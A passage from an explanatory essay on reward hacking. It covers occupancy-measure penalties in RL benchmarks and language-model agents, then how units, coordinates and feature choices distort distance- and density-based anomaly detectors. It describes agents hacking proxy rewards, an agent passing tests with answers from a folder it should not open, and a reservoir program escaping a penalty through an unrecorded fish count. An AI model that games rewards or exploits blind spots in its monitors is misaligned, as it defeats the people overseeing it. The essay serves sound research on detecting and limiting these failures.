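In the glucose task, none of the 21 weights the researchers tried for a penalty on action distributions improved on the base policy, whereas penalizing differences in state-action occupancy closed most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic model, occupancy penalties helped a little, but every method fell far short of training on the true reward.

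In the traffic model, a chi-squared penalty on states did worse than one on actions (−2.18 against −1.29) and barely improved on the base policy, while penalising state-action pairs gave the best result, −1.15. In the pandemic model, penalising states alone did better than penalising state-action pairs. Someone who wants to penalise the states reached therefore still has to decide whether to include the actions taken in them.

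The weights may be part of the explanation. *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching* (2022) proves that the KL divergence between state occupancies never exceeds the one between state-action occupancies, and the same is true of χ². At equal weight, the state penalty is therefore laxer. In traffic, a weight of 0.00004 stopped the hacking when the penalty used state-action pairs, but not when it used states alone, which gave a median of −42.24. The next weight tried for states, 0.0001, stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement. A value in between might have done better.

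Every figure in the table uses a weight chosen by looking at the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice. Under the theorem, the recommended weight is λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²), so the researchers tried chi-squared weights from 0.01 to 1 times σ_proxy. For state-action pairs, the best multiple was 0.2 in traffic, glucose and tomatoes, which would fit a correlation of r = 0.98. Even with the most cautious multiple, 1, the glucose policy scored −113.3, well below the base policy. A policy that truly maximised the penalised objective could not have scored that low, so the training presumably didn't reach the maximum.

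Chi-squared (χ²) usually matches or beats KL in the table, but the tomato figures understate KL, because the full results include 7.62 for KL on states at another weight. For the chatbot, the medians are close, but the KL runs vary much more. When another language model compared the trained chatbot's answers with the base model's, the five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time, while the KL runs won between 12% and 54%. The researchers attribute the worst KL runs to reward hacking. An answer that training has made 1,000 times more likely contributes about 7 to the average that defines KL and about 1,000 to the one that defines χ², so χ² penalises a few such answers far more heavily.

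### When no weight works

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether a penalty of this kind could pick out the desired policy. They trained three policies in each of four grid worlds. The first, which served as the reference, learned in a version of the world where hacking was impossible. The second learned from the observed reward and hacked it, and the third learned from the true reward. They then scored all three on observed reward minus λ times the occupancy divergence from the reference, and looked for any λ above zero that ranked the desired policy first.

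Suppose the reference policy gets an observed reward of 10, the desired policy 14 and the hacking policy 30, with divergences of 0, 2 and 6. The desired policy beats the reference only if λ, the weight on divergence, is below 4/2 = 2, and it beats the hacking policy only if λ is above 16/4 = 4. No value of λ meets both conditions. If the hacking policy's divergence were 12, the second condition would be λ > 1.6, so a weight of 1.8 would work. For any weight to work, the desired policy has to gain more observed reward over the reference per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. If the hacking policy is both more rewarding than the desired policy and closer to the reference, it scores higher at every weight.

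They repeated the exercise with ten random seeds and two ways of turning learned values into action probabilities. The table shows the share of seeds for which a suitable λ existed.

| Action probabilities | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded by value | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded by value | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
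| Best action, with 5% random exploration | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Best action, with 5% random exploration | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Nine of the sixteen entries are zero. Even where each seed has a suitable λ, that λ may differ between seeds. The results also depend heavily on how random the policies are. In Box Moving, where the agent pushes a box up or down a column, the second way of choosing actions raises the share from 0% to 60%.

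Opryshko and colleagues used the penalty only to rank existing policies, not to train new ones. Training could have found a fourth policy that improves on the reference without hacking but falls short of the ideal policy, and Theorem 5.1 guarantees no more than that. The penalty was also a rival to their own method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it and needs hacking-free data to start.

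Differences between the reference policies probably explain much of the contrast with the earlier tomato result. Laidlaw and colleagues started from a nearly ideal policy with some random moves added, so the improvement they wanted was close to the reference policy. In the later test, the agent's early training in a safer world left it further from the ideal. An occupancy penalty measures only distance from the reference policy, so it doesn't distinguish a large improvement from a large hack.

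### Chatbots and agents with tools

The chatbot results have no separate occupancy rows because the two kinds of closeness are the same there. In the usual set-up, the model writes one response to a prompt and the episode ends, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The occupancy of a prompt and response is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given the prompt. The prompt's probability is the same for both policies, so it cancels, and the occupancy divergence equals the action divergence averaged over prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this in Lemma A.6 for KL, chi-squared and the other f-divergences.

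Developers can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, with the text so far as the state. Lemma A.7 shows that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the per-token divergences. In general that sum is only an upper bound, but here it is exact because a given text can arise in only one way, by writing its tokens in order. Keeping only the last state therefore discards nothing.

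Lemma A.7 assumes a deterministic environment, but its proof also works when the environment's replies are random, provided that the state is the full transcript. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which concerns multi-turn conversations, defines the state this way, and *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also uses full histories. The latter notes that the environment draws its replies from the same distribution under both policies, so the replies' probabilities cancel as before. The paper that proves the lemma predicts that closeness in actions and closeness in states reached will differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools, but randomness alone does not make them differ when the state is the full transcript.

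The two measures do differ when the state describes the world instead of the transcript. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an agent works through a series of commands, and the reward depends on tests of the environment's final state, whatever path led there. Many transcripts can produce the same files. For example, an agent that copies ten folders in alphabetical order and one that copies them in reverse have very different transcripts but identical disks. A penalty on transcripts counts that difference, while a penalty on the final files does not. The penalty on files would also miss an agent that passed its tests by finding the answers in a folder it should not have opened, as long as it left the same files behind.

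Most work on occupancy for language-model agents has aims other than preventing reward hacking. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the usual constraint on actions with one on state-action occupancy so that small errors do not compound. If an agent reaches a state that the expert's examples don't cover, it has no expert actions to match, but matching the expert's occupancy still favours actions that lead back to states the examples do cover. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares a policy with a reference policy over whole trajectories written as text, and ignores randomness in the outcomes of actions "for simplicity".

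In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt several classic grid worlds in text, including the tomato world. In that world, GPT-5-mini, without any training on the task, averaged 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in true reward. The gap widened in the worlds where they trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. Larger models, finer credit assignment, different prompts, longer histories and a bonus for varied actions all failed to eliminate reward hacking. The remedies they list do not include a penalty on occupancy.

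## How units and coordinates change which outcome is furthest away

Suppose the reservoir's program must choose between two plans. One would cut the fish from 100 to 1, and the other would cut the algae in a standard sample from 1,000,000 cells to 999,000. If the designer penalises the change in each count, the penalty is 99 for the fish plan and 1,000 for the algae plan, so the program would kill nearly all the fish. If the designer takes base-10 logarithms of the counts first, the penalties are about 2 and 0.0004, so the program would remove a thousandth of the algae instead.

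Neither description loses information, since anyone can turn a count into a logarithm and back. Logarithms make equal ratios count equally, so a fall from 100 fish to 10 adds as much to the penalty as a fall from 10 to 1. That seems a better way to treat populations, but it fails when the last fish dies, because zero has no logarithm. Engineers often avoid this by adding a small constant to every count. The death of the last fish then adds 0.3 to the penalty if the constant is 1, and 3.0 if it is 0.001.

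### Units and straight-line distance

To calculate the Euclidean, or straight-line, distance between two states, we square the difference in each feature, add the squares and take the square root. Suppose a fast release of water raises the river by 0.5 metres and kills 2 fish, while a slow release raises it by 0.1 metres and kills 10. The table shows the distance between each outcome and the state before the release.

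| Unit of river level | Fast release | Slow release |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Steps of 5 centimetres | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Centimetres | 50.0 | 14.1 |

A program that picks the plan with the smaller distance would choose the fast release if its designer recorded the river level in metres, and the slow release if the designer used centimetres. This is because one dead fish counts as much as a one-metre rise in the river when the unit is metres, but only as much as a one-centimetre rise when the unit is centimetres.

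Changing the units can't reverse every comparison. If one plan raised the river more and also killed more fish than another, it would be further away whatever the units.

### Standardising and Mahalanobis distance

Standardising removes the units by dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation in some reference data, such as the operators' records. Suppose the river level in those records has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and the fish count has one of 5. The fast release is then 2.5 from the average and the slow release is 2.1. Switching to centimetres doesn't change these distances, because it multiplies both the differences in river level and their standard deviation by 100. But if the records came from calmer years, in which the fish count had a standard deviation of 2.5, the distances would be 2.6 and 4.0, and the slow release would be further away.

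Standardising treats each feature separately, so it ignores how features vary together. For example, two river gauges, one upstream and one downstream, might have readings with a correlation of 0.9. After heavy rain, both read two standard deviations above average. On another day, the upstream gauge reads two above and the downstream gauge two below, perhaps because something has blocked the river between them. The standardised distance from the average is 2.83 on both days, although the records contain many days like the first and hardly any like the second.

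Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. Its square is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of feature values, μ is the list of their averages in the reference data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For two standardised features a and b with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

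This gives a distance of 2.05 for the rainy day and 8.94 for the day when the gauges disagree.

Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of variables, including ones that mix features. If the new variables are y = Ax + b, the average becomes Aμ + b and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. Substituting these into the formula gives

(x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A (x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

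because each A cancels against its inverse. An engineer could, for instance, record the sum and the difference of the two gauges. The standardised distances would change from 2.83 on both days to 2.05 and 8.94, while the Mahalanobis distances would still be 2.05 and 8.94.

The formula gives the most weight to directions in which the reference data vary least. If the operators have kept some level within about a centimetre of its average, a rise of five centimetres counts as five standard deviations, whether or not the rise matters to anyone. If a feature never varied, Σ has no inverse and the distance is undefined. A common remedy is to add a small constant to each variance, but this makes the distance depend on the units again. The river's variance is 0.04 when its level is measured in metres and 400 when it is measured in centimetres, so adding 0.01 raises the variance by 25% in metres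 but has almost no effect in centimetres.

Nonlinear changes, such as taking logarithms, also alter the distance. Suppose three past samples contained 100,000, 1,000,000 and 10,000,000 algal cells, and two new samples contain 10,000 and 20,000,000. In raw counts, the average of the past samples is 3.7 million and the standard deviation is 4.5 million, so the larger new sample is further from the average, at 3.6 standard deviations compared with 0.8 for the smaller one. In logarithms, the smaller sample is further away, at 2.4 standard deviations compared with 1.6.

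### Unfamiliar images

Researchers use Mahalanobis distance to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those a model was trained on. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the usual method for image classifiers. The classifier turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The detector uses training images to compute the average features of each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. They set the distance threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and count how many unfamiliar ones also pass.

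In many models, this score depended heavily on the length of the feature vector. Images with short vectors passed as familiar whatever they showed, which helps explain why such detectors often miss plain black pictures. Müller and Hein divided every vector by its length before computing the averages and the covariance. Across 44 models, the average share of unfamiliar images that passed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, though three models got worse. For one model and one set of test images, the share fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

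Dividing a vector by its length discards the length, so part of the gain could come from losing that information. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) studies a wider family of changes, dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β. For every β except 1, the result still determines the original vector. With β = 0.5, vectors of length 4 and 100 become vectors of length 2 and 10. With β = 2, their lengths become 0.25 and 0.01, so the vector that was longer is now shorter.

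The best β varied widely between models and between sets of unfamiliar images. Across 12 models, an average of 37.2% of unfamiliar images passed with the original vectors, 36.0% with β = 1, and 35.3% when the researchers chose β separately for each model using only familiar images. These average gains are small, but the detector was the same throughout and, except at β = 1, had the same information.

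A detector that ignores linear changes isn't necessarily better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced the covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which turns it into straight-line distance in the network's own units. On the features of one common image network, detection improved at every step, even though the model described the familiar images less accurately each time. The scale of a network's features comes from its training, and in this case it probably carried useful information that Mahalanobis distance removes.

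### Probability density

Another approach is to flag whatever is improbable. A continuous variable takes any exact value with probability zero, so detectors use the probability density, which is probability per unit of the variable. If a new variable y = f(x) describes the same events, its density is

p_Y(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

With several variables, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant of f replaces |f′(x)|. It is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. The density rises where f squeezes points together.

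In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, a paper on searching for new particles, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) point out that linear changes of coordinates don't affect which events are rarest. These changes stretch the scale by the same factor everywhere, so when a density of 2 per metre becomes 0.02 per centimetre, every other density also shrinks a hundredfold. Nonlinear changes can alter how events rank by rarity.

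Suppose the river level x, measured in standard deviations from its average, follows the standard normal distribution, and an instrument instead reports y = tanh(x), which compresses large values towards 1 and −1. Each row of the table describes one river level.

| x | Density in x | Density in y = tanh(x) | Probability of a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.576 | 0.159 |
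| 2 | 0.054 | 0.764 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.449 | 0.00135 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.100 | 0.00003 |

The probability density at a level of 3 is about 90 times lower than at the average level in x, but higher than at the average level in y. Levels between 2.9 and 3.1 have a total probability of 0.0009, and tanh maps them to an interval 0.002 wide, which gives a density of about 0.45. Levels between −0.1 and 0.1 have a probability of 0.08, but tanh maps them to an interval 0.2 wide, so their density is only about 0.4.

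A detector that flags the 1% of levels with the lowest probability density would flag levels more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average if it measured density in x. If it measured density in y, it would flag levels more than 3.11 standard deviations from the average and levels within about 0.01 standard deviations of it. It would then miss a flood at 3 standard deviations and flag a day when the level was exactly average.

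### Perfect density models

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) turned this into a general argument. Other researchers had found that models trained on one set of images assigned higher density to images from a different set, and many blamed errors in the models. Le Lan and Dinh showed that the problem would remain even if the model matched the true density exactly.

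They start from a principle. With unlimited data and model capacity, a detector's verdict shouldn't change under any continuous, invertible change of representation. They compare this with classification, where a picture of a cat shows a cat whether the file is a bitmap or a JPEG. Density-based detectors violate the principle in several ways:

- Under weak assumptions, some invertible change makes the distribution uniform. In one dimension, it replaces each value with the probability of a lower one. Every point then has the same density, and nothing stands out.
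- The new densities can also follow almost any pattern s(x), as long as s is continuous and stays above some positive number. For one variable, z = ∫ p(x)/s(x) dx has density s(x) at the point x. With many variables, it is enough to change one of them this way. If s is 0.1 on some group of ordinary points and close to 1 elsewhere, the detector flags the ordinary points.
- With two or more variables, a change of representation can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution as it was. Knowing that the features follow a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't settle which events are outliers.

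These results also apply to the typicality test, which flags points whose log-density is far from the average. People use it because the densest point can be unusual in many dimensions. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away from it. After a change of coordinates that makes the distribution uniform, however, every point has exactly the average log-density, so the test flags none of them.

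Le Lan and Dinh admit that people rarely design features to defeat a detector. They reply that ordinary choices, such as how a camera responds to light, change the representation without anyone checking the effect on detection. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to a person. But the shades of black spread over 1,000 times as much of the colour space as the white pixels do, so black and white have equal densities and the detector flags only the grey. (The paper prints 1001⁻³ as the share of white, but equal densities require 1/1001.)

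In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) made a routine change to 20 photographs from a standard collection, converting their colours from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. Image researchers often report negative log-density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The conversion shifted the photographs' figures by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits. In earlier work by other researchers, a model trained on that collection averaged 3.46 bits on photographs from it and 2.39 on pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The shift varied between photographs by up to 1.58 bits, more than the 1.07-bit gap between the two collections, so the conversion could change which images count as more extreme.

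### Tail probabilities

The last column of the tanh table is the same in either variable. The river exceeds 3 exactly when the instrument reads above 0.995, so both events have probability 0.00135. Any increasing change of variable preserves such tail probabilities, and a decreasing one only swaps the upper and lower tails.

Even with one variable, some unusual values aren't in the tails. If the operators always set the gate near 20% or near 80%, a setting of 50% is in neither tail but would be very unusual. Le Lan and Dinh note that infinitely many regions contain 95% of a normal distribution, so leaving out the tails is only one option.

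With several variables, we also have to decide what "further out" means. Suppose the river level and the water temperature are independent and both standard normal. On Monday the level is 3 and the temperature 0, and on Tuesday both are 2. If we rank days by their largest reading, Monday is more extreme. If we rank them by the probability that both readings would be at least as high, Tuesday is more extreme, at 0.0005 against 0.0007. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes Monday's values to 2.12 and −2.12 and Tuesday's to 2.83 and 0, so Tuesday now has the largest value. The hard part is choosing a score for every day. Once someone has done that, the share of days with a higher score doesn't depend on the coordinates.

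### Ratios, gradients and better features

Le Lan and Dinh, Kasieczka and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all point to ratios of two densities. One density describes ordinary events and the other describes the anomalies someone expects. A change of variable divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Kasieczka and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two features. Each feature had a mean of 0 for ordinary events and 1 for anomalies, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. One detector flagged inputs that a neural network could not compress and rebuild well, and another flagged inputs with low density. Both worked reasonably well on the original features but failed after a change that made the ordinary events uniformly distributed. After a version of the tanh change, both systematically discarded the anomalies. A third detector learned to tell ordinary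 events from a mixture containing 10% anomalies, which amounts to learning a ratio, and it worked equally well in all three representations.

The ratio is also more useful than the density for finding anomalies. In an example from Li and colleagues, ordinary values average 0 and anomalies average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of ordinary values ranks points by their distance from 0 in either direction, while the ratio ranks them by how high they are. If we draw one ordinary value and one anomaly at random, the density ranks the anomaly as more extreme 85.5% of the time, and the ratio does so 92.1% of the time.

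The ratio requires a guess about the anomalies, and people who use plain density make such a guess without stating it. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) calls the choice of a reference measure and the choice of a representation "largely equivalent". In the reservoir example, ranking river levels by their density in y gives the same order as dividing their density in x by that of a background distribution that is uniform in y. That background puts 0.25% of its probability above a level of 3, almost twice as much as the river does. A distribution that is uniform in y isn't uniform in x, so the two representations imply different guesses.

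Physics sometimes suggests a reference for measuring density. For orbits, *Dynamical uncertainty geometry for nonlinear transport* (2026) recommends Liouville volume, a volume in position and momentum that motion under gravity preserves. It also warns that switching to another physical reference can change which states rank as densest. There is no equally obvious reference for a reservoir.

Dauncey and colleagues avoid the need for a background by using gradients, which measure how much the log-density of an input would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The stretching factor doesn't depend on the parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable average, currently 0, the gradient at a level x is x. It is 0 for an average day and 3 for the flood, even if the instrument reports tanh(x). Their detector, which uses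 the size of the gradient in each layer of a neural network, beat the typicality test for most combinations of models and image sets.

This protection requires the same model in both representations. An engineer who saw only the instrument's readings, y, might fit an ordinary normal distribution to them, and its gradients would differ. The size of a gradient also depends on the units of the parameters. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters, can be used to correct for those units. For the mean of a normal distribution, the corrected squared gradient is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

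Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that density fails on raw pixels because pixels group images by colour and texture, but works on the features of a good image network. Their results also depend heavily on which network is used. They measured AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. With the same density method and test images, the average AUROC was 63.8% on the features of a network called MAE and 93.2% on those of another, DINOv2. For photographs of plants and animals, it was 41.4% on MAE features, which is worse than guessing, and 99.3% on DINOv2 features.

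These networks discard information, so the comparison involves more than a change of coordinates. It still supports Ding and colleagues' claim that density can work in a suitable representation, but which representation is suitable depends on the purpose. *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of two car companies, one looking for new car models and the other for strange driving. Each would regard the other's anomalies as false alarms.

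The problem may be milder for ordinary tables of measurements than for images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as rare in tables. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, including independent features, if a model gives anomalies a higher density on average, the best achievable AUROC falls as the number of features grows. A reservoir with four features is closer to a table than to an image. But the problem can still occur with few features, since the tanh example needs only one.

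### Corners and edges

An outcome can also be extreme in a geometric sense that doesn't depend on distance or probability. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. An extreme point of a convex set is one that doesn't lie between two other points of the set. The corners of a square are extreme points, and so is every point on the edge of a disc.

A linear objective (a weighted sum of the variables) always has a maximum at an extreme point if the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded. If a maximum lies between two other feasible points, its score is a weighted average of theirs. Neither can score higher, so both must score the same, and we can move along the line through them to the edge of the set without changing the score. Repeating this along the edge leads to an extreme point.

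Affine maps, which are linear changes plus a fixed shift, send straight lines to straight lines, so invertible ones send extreme points to extreme points. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example, where the squares of the four attributes add up to at most 100, revenue plus engagement is highest when both are 7.07 and diversity and well-being are 0. This outcome is an extreme point, and it remains one if we replace revenue and diversity with their sum and difference, and do the same for engagement and well-being, even though none of the new variables is then at its limit.

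Suppose instead we record the square of each attribute, which loses no information because the attributes can't be negative. The constraint is now that the four new variables add up to at most 100. The same state is still best and still scores 14.1, but its coordinates are now (50, 50, 0, 0). That is halfway between (100, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 0, 0), so it is no longer an extreme point. The argument for linear objectives doesn't apply here because the objective is now a sum of square roots.

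An optimum on the boundary stays there under any change of coordinates that is continuous in both directions and keeps the same number of variables. Interior points likewise stay in the interior. With a single variable, the boundary points are also the extreme points, so a gate that is 0% or 100% open is at the end of its range under any such change, and the 60% setting that produces the most energy is always inside the range. Adding or dropping a variable can move a point from the boundary to the interior.

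## How the choice of features hides or creates extremes

A cube viewed from a distance along its main diagonal looks like a regular hexagon. Six of its eight corners appear at the corners of the hexagon, and the other two appear at the centre, along with the middle of the cube. If the cube represents three variables that each run from 0 to 1, those two corners are the states in which all three variables are at their minimum or all three are at their maximum. In the two-dimensional picture, both look the same as the state in which every variable is one half.

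An engineer could accidentally hide extreme water levels by choosing which features to store. Suppose three gauges along a river each report the water level as a fraction of the height of the bank, and the engineer saves space by storing only the differences between these readings. The stored numbers are all zero whether the river is dry, half full, or about to overflow at all three gauges.

### What projection can and cannot do

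A projection keeps some features, or some combinations of them, and discards the rest. It can hide a boundary point but cannot turn an interior point into a boundary point. If a state is in the interior of the feasible set, every state within some small distance r of it is also feasible. In a picture of the cube, those neighbours fill a disc of radius r around the state's image, so the image is an interior point too. The image of a boundary point can be in the interior of the picture or on its boundary. For example, a corner of the cube appears at the centre of a hexagon when we look along the diagonal through it, but at the corner of a square when we look straight at one face.

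If a state is on the boundary after we drop some features, it was also on the boundary before. The same isn't true of corners. For example, if we drop the height coordinate of a cube, we get a square. The midpoint of an upright edge isn't a corner of the cube, but it becomes a corner of the square.

Dropping a feature can't increase the straight-line distance between two states either, because it only removes a squared difference from the sum. The same holds for a slanted view, because we can rotate the axes until one points along the line of sight, which changes no distances, and then drop that axis. The two hidden corners are 1.73 apart in the cube but 0 apart in the picture.

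Dropping features can't increase Mahalanobis distance either. On the day when the two correlated gauges disagreed, the distance was 8.94 with both gauges and would be 2 with only one. The data-processing inequality is the counterpart for KL divergence. Merging features, however, can increase Euclidean distance. If two gauges both rise by a metre, that distance is 1.41 metres, but their sum rises by 2 metres.

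Dropping a feature can reverse a comparison, because it shrinks some distances more than others. Measured in metres and fish, the slow release of water, which killed more fish, was further from the starting state than the fast release (10.0 against 2.1). When fish are left out of the measurement, the distances are 0.1 for the slow release and 0.5 for the fast one, so the fast release is further away.

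### The reservoir without a fish count

Suppose the reservoir's sensors record the river level, the energy output and the algae, but nobody counts the fish. One night the program shuts the gate for six hours to save water. The river drops quickly and strands 30 of the 100 fish on gravel banks, where they die. By morning the river is back at its usual level, and during the day the program uses the saved water to make up the lost energy.

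All three recorded features are now close to their averages, so a penalty calculated from them will be close to zero, whatever its formula and however large its weight. The fish count, which isn't recorded, is six standard deviations below its average if its standard deviation is still 5. If saving water raises the program's score, the program has an incentive to do the same thing the next night.

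### Objectives that leave something out

The fish could also be missing from the program's objective. In the model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where only the robot changes the world, omitted attributes end at their floors if the process converges, but this need not be bad. The paper's second theorem identifies when it is. The condition is that, ignoring the floors, the set of feasible states whose true value is at least u is compact for every u. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. If the condition holds, every objective that omits an attribute eventually brings true value down to u or below, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If it fails, some incomplete objective avoids this.

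Diminishing returns make the condition plausible. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. Under some further assumptions, the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as that attribute grows. For example, extra advertising revenue eventually adds too little value to make up for the well-being lost in getting it.

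Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the floors may be too high for any harm to occur. In the recommender example with floors at zero, the system ends with a true value of 14.1 wherever it starts. That is a loss if all four attributes start at 5 (a total of 20) but a gain if they start at 3 (a total of 12).

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. The recommender's highest possible total with well-being at zero is 17.3, so the condition holds for the starting state worth 20 but not for the one worth 12.

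Neth also points out that the original condition rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Suppose we replace a value v with 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all states in the same order. Every state is then worth at least 0, and the feasible states are unbounded once we ignore the floors, so the condition fails. Actual Balance depends only on the order of the states, so the change doesn't affect it. This objection is partly technical, though, because the original proof treats one level of value at a time and so still shows that optimisation can push value as close to 0 as we like in a case like this.

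One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for the robot to hold the omitted attributes constant while it optimises the rest. If the recommender starts with every attribute at 3 and keeps diversity and well-being there, it can raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The robot would then have to track attributes missing from its objective, such as the number of fish in the reservoir. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown.

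In the other remedy, people replace the objective at regular intervals with one that covers the most sensitive attributes at that moment. In the recommender example, those are the scarcest ones. The choice doesn't depend on units, because changing an attribute's unit multiplies the added value and the added cost by the same factor. If people always choose the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant, the process converges to the best feasible state. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute, and they used a proxy because the attributes were hard to measure.

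### When the objective includes everything

One way out of edge instantiation that Yudkowsky lists is "full coverage", where the agent's goals include everything people care about. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) that including every attribute isn't enough if the objective trades them off wrongly. They assume that the feasible set is bounded and consider its Pareto frontier, the states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. For each state on the frontier, there is an objective that increases with every attribute and is highest at that state.

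In the recommender example, the state with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0 is on the frontier and is worth 10. An objective that leaves out two attributes and weights the other two correctly does better, producing a state worth 14.1. An objective that includes all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others produces a state worth 10.3. No objective that increases with every attribute can do worse than 10, because its maximum must be on the frontier.

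Another of their examples shows how the problem grows with the number of features. Two railway switches have four combinations of settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An objective that values the other three exactly as people do, but rates the crash highest, is wrong about a quarter of the states. Twenty switches would have more than a million combinations, so an objective could be wrong about fewer than one in a million and still rate the worst one highest. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such objectives exist, not how often training would produce them.

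Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure in bits how much information an objective carries about people's preferences. A designer who picks which 10 of 1,000 attributes to mention conveys at most 78 bits by that choice. The paper defines a catastrophe as doing much worse than an agent that knows nothing about either the world or people's preferences. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective over outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information. In the paper's model, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

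### Adding features

Recording more features reduces the risk of omitting something important, but it also gives an ordinary day more chances to look extreme. If n features are independent and each follows a normal distribution, the chance that at least one is more than three standard deviations from its average is 1 − 0.9973ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the limit, in standard deviations, that would keep the chance of a false alarm at 1%.

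| Number of features | Chance that at least one is beyond 3 | Limit for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.58 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 3.29 |
| 100 | 24% | 3.89 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 4.42 |

With 1,000 features, almost every state is extreme in some respect. Raising the limit solves this but makes the detector less sensitive. The loss of 20 fish, which is four standard deviations, would exceed the limit for 100 features but not the limit for 1,000.

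Adding variables also makes a random point more likely to be near a boundary. If we pick a random point in a cube, the chance that at least one variable is in the lowest or highest 5% of its range is 27% with three variables and 99.997% with 100.

Straight-line distance has a related problem. *Outlier Detection in High Dimensional Data* (2019) warns that small random changes in many features can turn a normal point into an outlier. If every feature moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the state moves by 0.2 with four features and by 3.2 with 1,000.

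Extra features can also hide a real disaster. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) note in *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* that irrelevant attributes can conceal relevant information in such data. For n independent, standardised features, the squared distance from the average state is typically about n, with a standard deviation of √(2n). A fall of six standard deviations in the fish count raises the expected squared distance by 35. That increase is more than 12 times the standard deviation of the squared distance with four features, but less than 0.8 times with 1,000, where the distance alone would not reveal the fall.

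One response is to look at a few features at a time. *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2025) argues that a single low-dimensional view may not be enough, and describes methods that run detectors on several. This would work for the cube, since the corner that disappears along the diagonal is obvious from the front. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and an ordinary state will look strange in some of them. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) lists both the size of this search and the bias that comes from searching through data as known problems.

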